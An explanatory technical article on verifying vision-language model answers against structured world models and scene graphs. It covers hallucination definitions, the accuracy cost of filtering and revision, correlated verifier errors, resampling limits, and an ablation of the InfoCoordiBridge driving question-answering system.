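# Checking a language model's answers against a structured world model: effects on hallucination and accuracy

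## How an answer is checked against a record of the scene

Language models that answer questions about photographs, driving footage or simulated rooms sometimes assert things that are not there. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input, can describe a bicycle in an empty lane as fluently as it describes the lane. Researchers call such a claim a hallucination. One family of remedies puts a written description of the scene between the sensors and the language model. Software turns the raw input into a structured world model: an explicit, machine-readable record of the objects present, their attributes and states, and the relations between them. The language model drafts an answer from that record, and a further component, the verifier, compares the draft with the record before the system releases it. (Elsewhere "world model" often means a neural network that predicts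 what happens next. The record here is plain data that a person could open and read.)

This method is attractive because a program can compare a sentence with a list of facts but not with an actual street. However, the list may be wrong. Evaluating the check requires separate measurements of whether it makes released answers true more often and how many correct answers it rejects.

### A van, a pedestrian and four components

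*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its driving system, InfoCoordiBridge, with a scene from a public driving dataset. In the scene, a car approaches a junction next to roadworks. A white van moves slowly ahead of it, and a pedestrian stands near the crossing.

The first step is perception, and the sensors give conflicting results. The camera's detector labels the vehicle a van. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, picks up a shape in about the same place, and its detector labels that an SUV. The camera detects the pedestrian, but the radar does not. Software then has to match detections of the same object and choose which label to keep. InfoCoordiBridge chooses labels by a weighted vote, which results in "van" here, and it keeps the pedestrian based on the camera's detection alone.

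The result of that step is the structured world model. In simplified form, with the relations written out, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "entities": [
    {"id": "Veh_12", "type": "van", "seen_by": ["camera", "lidar"],
     "disagreement": {"camera": "van", "lidar": "SUV"}},
    {"id": "Ped_03", "type": "pedestrian", "seen_by": ["camera"],
     "note": "no radar detection"}
  ],
  "relations": [
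    ["Veh_12", "ahead_of", "own_car"],
    ["Ped_03", "near", "crossing"]
  ]
}
```

The same content also makes a scene graph, a structured world model whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations:

```
Veh_12 (van)         --ahead of-->  own car
Ped_03 (pedestrian)  --near-->      crossing
```

*3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition for three-dimensional scenes. A graph consists of a set of nodes, a set of directed edges, a function that links each node to the points it occupies in a map, and two functions that assign attributes to nodes and edges. An optional labelling sorts the nodes into layers, such as objects within rooms within floors. Any of these parts may carry a time index, so that a door's opening angle or a pedestrian's position can change while its node stays the same.

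The language model then drafts an answer. If asked what is ahead and what the car should do, it might write that a van is ahead and a pedestrian is near the crossing, so the car should slow down. The verifier finds both objects and both relations in the record, so it accepts the answer.

### What the verifier looks for

To see how the checks work, suppose the model writes a worse draft: "An SUV is ahead, a cyclist is overtaking on the right, and the pedestrian is well clear of the crossing, so keep your speed."

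The cyclist fails an existence check because no entity in the record has that type. "SUV" fails an attribute check because Veh_12 has the type "van". The pedestrian's position fails a relation check. A verifier can do these three checks by looking things up in the record. Checking whether the advice to keep speed follows from the scene also requires someone to add a rule, for instance that a car slows down when a pedestrian is near a crossing.

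*World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) divides the check into more separate tests, for physics questions about images. The model must write out an initial state, the change it predicts, the resulting state and an answer. The verifier tests whether the required fields are present and well-formed, whether the stated objects and directions match the scene, and whether the predicted change obeys physical constraints (an object under a net force to the right should not accelerate to the left). It also tests whether the final answer is correct and whether it agrees with the model's written steps. Each test returns "valid", "invalid" or "abstain", which covers cases such as a slope with unspecified friction. The tests of the scene and of the answer's correctness require a gold state, a true description available because someone generated or annotated the scene. These two tests are therefore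 tools for evaluation, since a car in traffic has only its own record of the scene and no gold state to compare against.

The record above lists no cyclist, so a verifier may conclude either that there is no cyclist or only that nothing in the record supports the claim of one. The first conclusion is safe only if the record is complete, and a sensor has already missed the pedestrian. InfoCoordiBridge's verifier prompt rules out any object identifier missing from the record and specifies the label "unsupported" for claims that the record cannot settle.

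### What happens after a verdict

A verdict can be just pass or fail, but it usually includes more. *MM-CondChain* (2026) uses a model-based verifier to control quality while building a benchmark, and the verifier returns a pass-or-fail flag, the reasons and a repair hint.

When a draft fails the check, the simplest response is to reject it and abstain, which leaves the user with no answer. Many systems first try to repair the draft. InfoCoordiBridge sends the verifier's comments back to the language model for a limited number of rounds. If the draft still fails, the system halves its stated confidence, flags it and releases it anyway. *DRScaffold* (2026), which generates scene graphs as training data, appends the verifier's feedback to the prompt and regenerates up to five times. Bourigault tries both a single revision and generating 4, 8 or 16 candidates, then choosing one using the verifier's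 score.

All of these revise the text but leave the evidence unchanged. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of going back to the image. Its system has no written record of the scene. It scores each claim by how much more probable the claim becomes when the model is given the image instead of a blank one. The system asserts claims with high scores, withholds those with very low scores, and checks borderline claims against enlarged crops of the image. On a balanced set of claims about which objects are present, a filter that could not look again had to withhold more than 80% of the claims to keep hallucinations below 5%.

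Repair also depends on the language model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a study of error correction during reasoning, points out that detecting errors efficiently is not enough, because the model must also be able to recover from an error once it is told about it.

### Code, a second model, or the same model again

*Eidoku* (2025) explains why the probability that a language model assigns to its own words is not an adequate substitute for the verifier. Probability measures how well a statement fits the patterns the model has learned, and a statement can fit them well without any support in the given context. For example, a model would probably mention a traffic light at the crossing, even though the record doesn't contain one.

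A verifier made of ordinary code looks up Veh_12, reads its type and compares it with the draft answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* argues that such checks can run alongside generation with little overhead, since they need no further call to a language model. However, if the draft calls the van a "light commercial vehicle", a plain string comparison finds no match and rejects a correct answer (a false rejection). Designers get around this by making the model answer in fixed fields or cite object identifiers, but the verifier then does not check anything that does not fit the fields.

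A separate language model can read free text and will recognise the synonym, but it also makes errors of its own. These may resemble the errors it is supposed to catch, which would make it less useful as a check. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

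Self-checking, used in InfoCoordiBridge, is the easiest option to build. The model that wrote the draft receives a new prompt and judges it. The evidence on self-checking in general is mixed. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how deceptive each writer's errors were. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On a set of hard reasoning questions, self-checking scored 0.886 for Qwen-7B, compared with 0.555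 for a simple likelihood score. On questions built around common misconceptions, self-checking scored 0.363 for TinyLlama, compared with 0.562 for the likelihood score.

The judge had no scene record in either study. A record should help, because the draft could then be compared with information from outside the model, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

Any verifier must receive the same evidence as the model that wrote the draft. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (2026), for example, numbers its pieces of evidence and requires citations to them. If the verifier's list differs from the model's by even one entry, a correct citation points to the wrong item, the verifier flags it as fabricated, and the system starts an unnecessary retry.

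### Agreement with the record and truth about the street

So far "hallucination" has meant asserting something that is not there, which leaves open what the assertion is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every use of the word depends on three choices, which authors often leave unstated. The reference world fixes what counts as true. The view fixes how much of that world the model is given. The conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Given these choices, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

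The paper's opening example is a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model reads it, is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination relative to the passage, although it is correct relative to the actual world.

Under this definition, an unknown claim is not a hallucination. Older work on summarisation is stricter and counts statements that the source can neither confirm nor refute as "extrinsic" hallucinations. Verifiers that flag unsupported claims apply the same standard. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers, and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its reference. The definition also excludes some errors. For example, a draft that correctly places the pedestrian near the crossing but then advises the driver to keep speed contains what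 Liu, Gangal and colleagues call a planning error.

In the van example, suppose the lidar was right and the vehicle is an SUV, but the weighted vote recorded it as a van. The verifier would then pass the false answer "a van is ahead" (a false acceptance) and turn down the true answer "an SUV is ahead" (a false rejection). Improving the comparison would not prevent either error, because the verifier compared both answers with the record correctly and the record itself was wrong.

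Liu, Shi and colleagues describe their record as the "single source of truth". Under the unified definition, this is a conflict policy, meaning that the record takes precedence when another description disagrees with it. The policy doesn't show that the record matches the street. A verifier can directly measure grounding, the degree to which the record supports an answer's claims, but grounding indicates that an answer is correct only to the extent that the record is accurate. A record can also become outdated, for example when a pedestrian steps off the kerb a moment after the snapshot. Rotondi and colleagues note that most methods keep a single estimate of the state of the world even though occlusion and ambiguous matches leave several possibilities open. The JSON above does a little better because it preserves the disagreement between camera and lidar, so a verifier that read this field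 could decline to rule on the vehicle's type.

### Why fewer hallucinations is not enough

A system that says less makes fewer false statements, so a fall in hallucination can be misleading even when answers are checked against the street itself. Three other measures are therefore needed. Raw accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, with refusals counted as wrong. Coverage is the share of all questions that it answers at all. Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it gets right.

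Take 100 questions for which the drafts contain 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Raw accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every draft | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Withhold half at random | 35 | 15 | 50 | 15% | 35% | 50% | 70% |
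| Withhold 25 that a verifier flags | 65 | 10 | 25 | 10% | 65% | 75% | 87% |

Withholding answers by coin toss halves the hallucination rate, but it also halves the number of right answers and leaves the remaining answers no more reliable than before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, attribute the apparent improvement to scoring, because a hallucination rate taken over all questions treats a refusal as if it were a correct answer, while raw accuracy treats it as if it were an error. The verifier in the last row does better than chance, since 20 of the 25 drafts it withholds are wrong, but it also withholds five right answers. Withholding alone can never raise raw accuracy above the drafts' original 70%, which requires correcting wrong drafts.

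Selective accuracy alone can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues compare a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with a talkative one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model has higher selective accuracy and a lower hallucination rate over all questions (0.05% against 8%), but its raw accuracy is only 4.95%, against 72% for the talkative model. These figures also don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the talkative one might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. A fair comparison would test both models at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined error rate on answered questions, so its selective accuracy is undefined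 too.

Coverage also depends on the unit counted. Xu and colleagues define it as the share of claims the system asserts, so a verifier lowers coverage when it deletes one doubtful sentence from a five-sentence answer. If the unit were the question, the same deletion would leave coverage unchanged. An ablation, which removes one component and measures what changes, can isolate the verifier's contribution. But if the only reported result is that hallucinations rose without the verifier, readers cannot tell whether it was correcting answers or just suppressing them.

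## What theory predicts about the cost in accuracy

Suppressing answers and correcting them affect accuracy differently, and the difference can be calculated with simple algebra. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct, meaning true of the scene regardless of what the record contains. Let *a* be the share of correct drafts that the verifier accepts, and *b* the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. Accuracy also depends on what revision does to the drafts that the verifier rejects.

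The running example uses the invented values *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3. The value of *b* is not especially pessimistic, because the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers when verifying answers to a set of mathematics problems.

### Filtering

The simplest policy releases the accepted drafts and withholds the rest.

```
raw accuracy        =  pa
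wrong answers       =  (1 - p)b
coverage            =  pa + (1 - p)b
selective accuracy  =  pa / (pa + (1 - p)b)
```

Since *a* is at most 1, raw accuracy cannot exceed *p*. Selective accuracy rises above *p* whenever *a* is greater than *b*. In the example, filtering cuts wrong answers from 40% to 12% of all questions and correct answers from 60% to 54%. Coverage is 66%, and 82% of the released answers are correct.

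For every 100 questions, the filter rejects 6 right answers and 28 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 6/28 (about a fifth) as much harm as a right answer does good. Raw accuracy doesn't include this harm, so any filter that rejects some right answers lowers it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real case from software repair, where a language model judged patches written by a coding agent. With one attempt per task, the filter lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so it rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

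When a verifier gives a score, moving its threshold trades *a* against *b*. Statistical methods that guarantee an error rate set this threshold, but they still have to withhold some answers to meet the guarantee.

### Revision

Suppose the system sends rejected drafts back to the language model and releases whatever the model returns. Let *k* be the share of wrongly rejected answers that are still correct after revision, and *r* the share of rightly rejected answers that the model corrects.

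```
accuracy    =  pa + p(1 - a)k + (1 - p)(1 - b)r
break-even:    (1 - p)(1 - b)r  =  p(1 - a)(1 - k)
```

The left side of the break-even condition represents wrong drafts that become right, and the right side represents right drafts that become wrong. With *k* = 0.5, accuracy after revision in the example is 64% if *r* = 0.25 and 58.4% if *r* = 0.05. It stays at the original 60% when *r* is about 0.107.

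Revision at *r* = 0.25 is more accurate than filtering but produces more hallucinations. It releases an answer to every question, so 36% of its answers are wrong, three times the 12% under filtering. A second check on the revised drafts would give a result in between. If the same *a* and *b* applied to that check, the system would get 63% of questions right and 19% wrong, and withhold answers to 18%.

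Breaking even also gets harder as the drafts improve. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for any extra model call. The share of wrong answers that the call corrects must exceed *p*/(1 − *p*) times the share of right answers that it corrupts. This multiplier is 3 when *p* = 0.75 and 19 when *p* = 0.95. For the verifier in the example, the required repair rate rises from 0.107 at *p* = 0.6 to 0.64 at *p* = 0.9. Above roughly *p* = 0.93, it exceeds 1, so even correcting every wrong answer would not make up for the right answers that the verifier corrupts.

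Reitich applies this accounting to GPT-4 results on 200 school mathematics problems, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024. Self-correction reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183. The model had only nine wrong answers to repair, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones. The exact number can't be determined from the published totals. In a second version, the experimenters used the known solutions to keep the model from changing correct answers (*a* = 1). The score rose to 195, so the model repaired four wrong answers and spoiled none.

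The same pattern appears in *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions. Across five models, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something correct. The loss was largest on easy questions (2.6%) and smallest on hard ones (1.1%), as expected from the multiplier. An external record might do better than self-criticism, though making it reliable is difficult. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available.

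Both *k* and *r* need careful measurement. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) use an equivalent formula for models that revise their answers when their confidence is low. They point out that *k* is near zero for open-ended questions, since almost any change to a right answer makes it wrong. With *k* = 0, the break-even repair rate in the example doubles to 0.214.

They also found that many apparent repairs are only changes in formatting. The scoring program cannot read the first answer and marks it wrong, but it can read the second. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common enough to matter, these formatting effects changed accuracy more than real changes of answer did. A verifier that requires fixed fields can lead to the same mistake, because a model that only fills in a missing field can appear to have corrected a claim about the scene.

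*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models each round of revision with two constant probabilities, one that a right answer stays right and one that a wrong answer becomes right. Under this model, repeated revision moves accuracy towards a fixed level. In the example with *r* = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.175, and accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, then 67%, and eventually about 78%. With *r* = 0.05, it falls towards 41%. It is doubtful that the probabilities stay constant, however, because errors that survive the first round are probably harder to fix than those it corrected.

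### When the record is wrong

So far *a* and *b* have described the verifier and the record together. To separate them, suppose the verifier accepts a draft if and only if the record supports everything in it. Let *u* be the share of correct drafts that the record fails to support, because it omits or contradicts something true. Let *v* be the share of wrong drafts that the record supports, because it contains the same falsehood. Then *a* = 1 − *u* and *b* = *v*.

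A flawless verifier with *u* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.3 therefore reproduces the running example. Every released answer agrees with the record, but 18% of them are false.

Omissions also reduce accuracy more as answers get longer. If the record contains each true claim with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it fully supports a correct answer of five claims about 90% of the time. At 0.95 per claim, the figure is about 77%. These figures are only a guide, because real omissions cluster. For example, a record that misses a pedestrian also omits every true claim about that pedestrian.

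Errors in the record also harm revision. If the record lists an SUV as a van, the verifier's comment on a correct draft directs the model to write "van". A model that follows such comments closely will have a high *r* when the record is right and a *k* near zero when the record is wrong. A false draft that agrees with the record never reaches the revision step.

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) reports a similar pattern in case studies from mathematics, behaviour monitoring, medical diagnosis and programming. Every verification failure came from the material the verifier was given to check or the reference it was given to check against, not from its judgement. One verifier passed all 42 of its own test cases but received wrongly formulated subproblems from the model it was supposed to check. Yin also notes that checking proposed answers cannot show whether any are missing. In the street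 scene, "a van is ahead" passes every lookup but omits the pedestrian.

### Errors that the answerer and the verifier share

*b* depends on the answerer as well as the verifier, because it is an average over the wrong drafts that this answerer writes. Suppose a verifier misses 90% of errors about partly hidden objects and 10% of all other errors. Then *b* is 0.18 if a tenth of the wrong drafts concern partly hidden objects, and 0.5 if half of them do. The filter in the running example would release wrong answers to about 7% of questions in the first case and 20% in the second.

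Models with similar training are likely to make errors on the same scenes, so the verifier is likely to be least accurate where the answerer is wrong. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study of 14 open models that missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Yin therefore treats a second language model as external to the first but not independent of it.

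A structured world model should weaken this link for mistakes in reading the record, but not for mistakes in the record itself, which the answerer and the verifier both take as given. Let *w* be the share of wrong drafts that repeat a falsehood from the record, and *t* the share of other wrong drafts that the verifier accepts. If the verifier passes everything that the record supports,

```
b  =  w + (1 - w)t
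```

As language models get better at reading the record, reading mistakes disappear and *w* approaches 1. The system then gives fewer wrong answers, but the verifier catches a smaller share of them. The language model and the verifier need the same evidence to prevent spurious rejections, but this also means that they share the record's errors.

Adding more checks of the same kind helps less if they tend to fail on the same drafts. Two checks would pass 9% of the wrong drafts in the example (0.3 × 0.3) if they failed independently, but 30%, the same as one check, if they failed on exactly the same drafts. Han works out the cases in between by giving each wrong draft its own probability of passing a check. The drafts that survive early checks are mostly the ones with high probabilities, so each further check removes fewer of them. In a calculation where half the drafts are correct, *b* =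 0.3 and the correlation between verdicts is 0.3, five checks leave 4.7% of the released answers wrong. If the checks failed independently, the figure would be 0.24%.

Adding checks cannot remove errors that pass every check. If 60% of drafts are correct and a tenth of the wrong ones are undetectable, selective accuracy cannot rise above about 94%, even if the verifier never rejects a correct draft. When false rejections also accumulate, extra checks can lower selective accuracy. In one of Han's calculations, it peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. These results come from a model that was tested on synthetic data and uses one number to represent everything the checks have in common.

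Real judges show the problem on some tasks but not others. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on two sets of questions. On mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the accepted answers became slightly less reliable overall. On graduate-level science questions, the majority vote helped, lowering the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

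Different kinds of verifier should share fewer errors. In a synthetic model, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) combined four verifiers with independent blind spots and rejected a draft if any of them rejected it. The share of blind-spot errors that got through fell from 0.76 to 0.40. But this rule also rejects more correct drafts. Four independent verifiers that each accept 90% of correct drafts would together accept only 66%. For scene records, a second sensor or a fresh look at the image would probably provide more independence than a second model reading the same JSON.

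### Drawing several drafts instead of revising one

A system can also respond to a rejection by generating a new draft from scratch. Revision starts from the rejected text and the verifier's comment, so it can use the information in the comment but can also repeat any mistakes in it. A new draft doesn't use the comment, so it can succeed only if the model sometimes answers the question correctly without help and the verifier accepts that answer.

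For a system that releases the first accepted draft, or one chosen at random from the accepted drafts, Iyengar proves an exact formula. In the terms used here, with selective accuracy and coverage both measured on single drafts of the same question:

```
accuracy with N drafts  =  selective accuracy × (1 - (1 - coverage)^N)
```

Resampling can raise accuracy above *p*, which filtering a single draft cannot do, but only up to the selective accuracy, the share of accepted answers that are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false acceptances impose such a ceiling whatever the computing budget. A weak model therefore cannot catch up with a strong one by resampling if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers.

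The spread of difficulty across questions affects both the accuracy ceiling and how quickly accuracy approaches it. The table applies the formula to two cases with the same averages as the running example. In the first, the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question. In the second, it is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, and the checker judges each new draft afresh.

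| Drafts allowed | Equal difficulty: right | Equal difficulty: wrong | All-or-nothing: right | All-or-nothing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 72.4% | 16.1% | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 59.9% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 17.9% | 60.0% | 30.4% |
| No limit | 81.8% | 18.2% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

If all questions are equally hard, four drafts raise accuracy by 27 points and wrong answers by 6 points. In the all-or-nothing case, they raise accuracy by only 6 points and wrong answers by 18, because the system keeps requesting drafts until the verifier accepts a wrong one. Real tasks fall between these two cases. Iyengar gives the example of a small Llama model that answered correctly in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The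 actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Uneven difficulty also makes an answer less likely to be right if it is accepted only after earlier rejections. Stroebl and colleagues model programming tasks as either easy (58% of tasks, with 87% of drafts correct) or hard (42%, with 13% correct), and assume a verifier that accepts every correct draft and a quarter of the wrong ones. Their formulas imply that an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. One rejection lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%, so an answer accepted on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), in which human experts re-examined accepted solutions to mathematics problems, likewise found that false acceptances were more common where the model had needed more attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues set the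 penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined.

Some systems instead score all the drafts and release the one with the highest score. Their accuracy is then limited by the reliability of the top scores, which may be higher or lower than that of accepted drafts in general. Iyengar compared the two methods on the questions used for the judges. Choosing the top score from a combined set of verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy in mathematics, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On the science questions it gave about 43%, less than a single judge call. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much a perfect selector could gain on a benchmark of command-line tasks. When they pooled the runs of every system on the public leaderboard, 98.9% of tasks had at least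 one successful run, while their own verifier-based system solved 86.5%.

### Verifier error rates are not constants

All these formulas treat *a* and *b* as fixed properties of a verifier, but both also depend on the model whose answers it checks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models make more surface errors that verifiers easily reject, such as contradicting themselves. Iyengar measured how often a fixed set of programming tests accepted wrong programs, and the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early small model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o.

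This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives on the same kind of test, because the two studies divide by different totals. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues count the share of passing programs that are wrong. A weak model writes so many wrong programs that they can make up a large part of the passing ones even when *b* is low. Replacing the language model in a scene-checking system therefore requires measuring *b* again, even if the verifier is unchanged.

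Error rates also vary with the difficulty of the question, so averaging them can distort a forecast. Iyengar used average judge error rates to predict the gain from nine judge calls instead of one on the science questions, with 64 drafts per question. The predicted gain was 10.0 points, but the measured gain was 4.8. Using each question's own error rates gave a prediction of 4.6.

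## A driving system tested with and without its verifier

A verifier's error rates depend on the language model and the questions, so researchers need to measure its effect on a complete system. Liu and colleagues ran InfoCoordiBridge, the driving system behind the van example, with and without its verification loop. Removing the loop lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 62.8% to 62.1% and raised the rate at which answers mentioned objects absent from the record, from 8.0% to 10.7%. Most of the system's advantage over a plain language model came from other components. The rate of mentioning absent objects also means little unless readers know how good the record is.

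### How four sets of detections become one record

Four perception programs process the sensor data. One handles camera images, one lidar and one radar, and the fourth, BEVFusion, combines camera and lidar data in an overhead map. Each program produces typed facts in JSON, such as an object's class, position and confidence score, and a short plain-language description. Only the typed facts go into the record. The language model later receives the descriptions as background and is instructed not to take any new objects from them.

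The software first converts the lidar, radar and BEVFusion detections to a common coordinate system centred on the car. It then has to decide which detections belong to the same object. It considers only pairs that lie within a set distance of each other (a step called gating) and gives each remaining pair a cost:

```
cost  =  distance  +  penalty if the classes differ  +  penalty for a difference in size
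```

If the software has estimates of how uncertain the positions are, it scales the distance to account for them, so a one-metre gap counts for less between two imprecise detections than between two precise ones.

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. Suppose lidar detection L1 costs 1.0 to match with BEVFusion detection B1 and 1.5 with B2, while L2 costs 1.2 to match with B1 and 4.0 with B2. Taking the lowest-cost pair first would match L1 with B1 and leave L2 with B2, for a total of 5.0. The algorithm instead matches L1 with B2 and L2 with B1, for a total of 2.7.

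InfoCoordiBridge first matches lidar detections with those from BEVFusion, then attaches radar detections with compatible speeds. It adds camera detections last because they have a position in the image but no measured distance. To match them, the software projects each three-dimensional box into the image and looks for an overlapping camera box.

The software normally creates no entry for a camera detection that matches nothing, because it cannot place the detection on the map. This is hard to reconcile with the van example, where the camera is the only source for the pedestrian's entry. The rule makes an exception if something supplies a position, such as a detector that estimates depth from images, but the description of the camera program treats depth as optional. Without a depth estimate, the pedestrian would be missing from the record, and the verifier would flag a correct answer that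 mentioned the pedestrian.

Matched detections may still disagree about an object's position, speed or class. For each attribute, the software gives every source a weight that is the product of five factors:

```
weight  =  suitability × track record × confidence × certainty × agreement
```

Suitability reflects what a sensor measures well, such as position for lidar and speed for radar. The track record is a running average of how well the source's earlier reports matched the fused estimates. Confidence is the detector's own score, certainty depends on the measurement's margin of error, and agreement depends on how close the report is to the current estimate.

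The agreement factor falls steeply with distance from the current estimate. By the published formula, a report keeps 37% of its weight at one standard deviation and 2% at two. This limits the damage from a faulty sensor, but it also discounts a sensor that is right when the others are wrong.

The software uses these weights to average positions and speeds. Because BEVFusion draws on the same kinds of sensor data as the camera and lidar programs, the software uses a more cautious formula to keep their shared errors from being treated as independent confirmation. It chooses classes by a weighted vote without this correction, so the same camera evidence may count twice. As a made-up example, suppose the camera has a weight of 0.6 and gives "van" a probability of 0.8, while lidar has a weight of 0.4 and gives "van" 0.3. "Van" then wins with a score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, against 0.40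 for "SUV". If the winning score is below a threshold, or a source's measurement is too far from the fused value, the software flags the attribute as ambiguous.

The result is a single record called the SceneSummary. Each entry has an identifier, a class, a position, a speed, a size, the contributing sensors and any flags. On the driving dataset nuScenes, fusion cut duplicate reports from 25.0% to 0.7% of the list. When two sources reported conflicting attributes for the same annotated object, the fused record had one entry with the right attributes in 91.7% of cases. The system's mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 70.9%, slightly lower than the 71.7% of the best conventional method in the comparison.

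### From the record to a released answer

The language model responds to a fixed sequence of prompts. In the first, it converts the SceneSummary into a standard list of entities and relations. It may calculate new values, such as the distance between two objects, only from recorded ones. In the second, it lists risks and rates the severity and urgency of each from 1 to 5. In the third, it receives the user's question and gives a decision in JSON and a written justification, which must cite an object's identifier for every factual claim.

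The verification prompt then gives the same language model the SceneSummary, the decision and the justification. The model follows a checklist to find identifiers that are not in the record; types, positions, speeds or sizes that contradict the record; and claims that the record cannot settle. It returns a verdict of "consistent", "minor" or "major", with a comment.

Unless the verdict is "consistent", the system prompts the model to remove or correct the claims at fault or, if it cannot resolve a conflict, to choose a more cautious action and lower its confidence. The system never checks the last revision allowed by the limit on rounds. With a limit of one round, it would therefore flag the revised answer and halve its confidence even if the revision had fixed everything.

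The verification prompt omits the user's question, which limits what the loop can correct. Suppose the user asks how many moving cars are ahead, and the draft answer is that three cars are ahead, with their identifiers, although only one is moving. Every claim agrees with the record, so the verifier has nothing to correct. The checklist also doesn't cover omissions or whether the recommended action follows from the facts. These gaps may help explain why the loop hardly changed the number of correct answers.

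### What each component contributed

The test questions come from two sources. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated about 460,000 questions and answers for *NuScenes-QA* by applying 66 templates to scene graphs built from human annotations. Liu and colleagues produced the second set, Waymo-QA, by applying similar templates to another driving dataset. The reference answers therefore come from scene annotations, not from InfoCoordiBridge's own record.

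The table gives the ablation results as percentages averaged over the two sets. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, and fact consistency is the share that agree with the SceneSummary. The last column is the rate at which answers mention entities absent from the scene representation.

| Version | Exact match | Decision accuracy | Fact consistency | Hallucinated-entity mentions |
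|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw detection text, one prompt | 47.6 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 42.8 |
| Fused record, one prompt | 55.8 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 18.6 |
| Staged prompts and loop, no fused record | 56.6 | 68.8 | 79.8 | 16.9 |
| Fused record and staged prompts, no loop | 62.1 | 74.0 | 87.3 | 10.7 |
| Full system | 62.8 | 74.7 | 92.3 | 8.0 |

Mentions of hallucinated entities fell by 34.8 points, from 42.8% to 8.0%. If the fused record is added first, then staged prompting, then the loop, they account for 24.2, 7.9 and 2.7 points of the fall, respectively. The corresponding gains in exact match are 8.2, 6.3 and 0.7 points.

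This split depends on the order in which the components are added. When the staged prompts and the loop are added first, as in the third row, they account for 25.9 points of the fall and the fused record for only 8.9. Averaged over both orders, the record contributes 16.6 points and the prompting workflow, including the loop, 18.3. The order matters because either component removes many of the same errors, and those errors are counted toward whichever is added first.

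The loop was tested only as the last addition, so the 2.7 points measure what it adds to a system that already has a fused record and carefully staged prompts. It might have removed more hallucinations from the single-prompt version, since there would have been more left to remove. The version without the loop appears only in the averaged results, so it is unclear whether the loop helped on both sets of questions.

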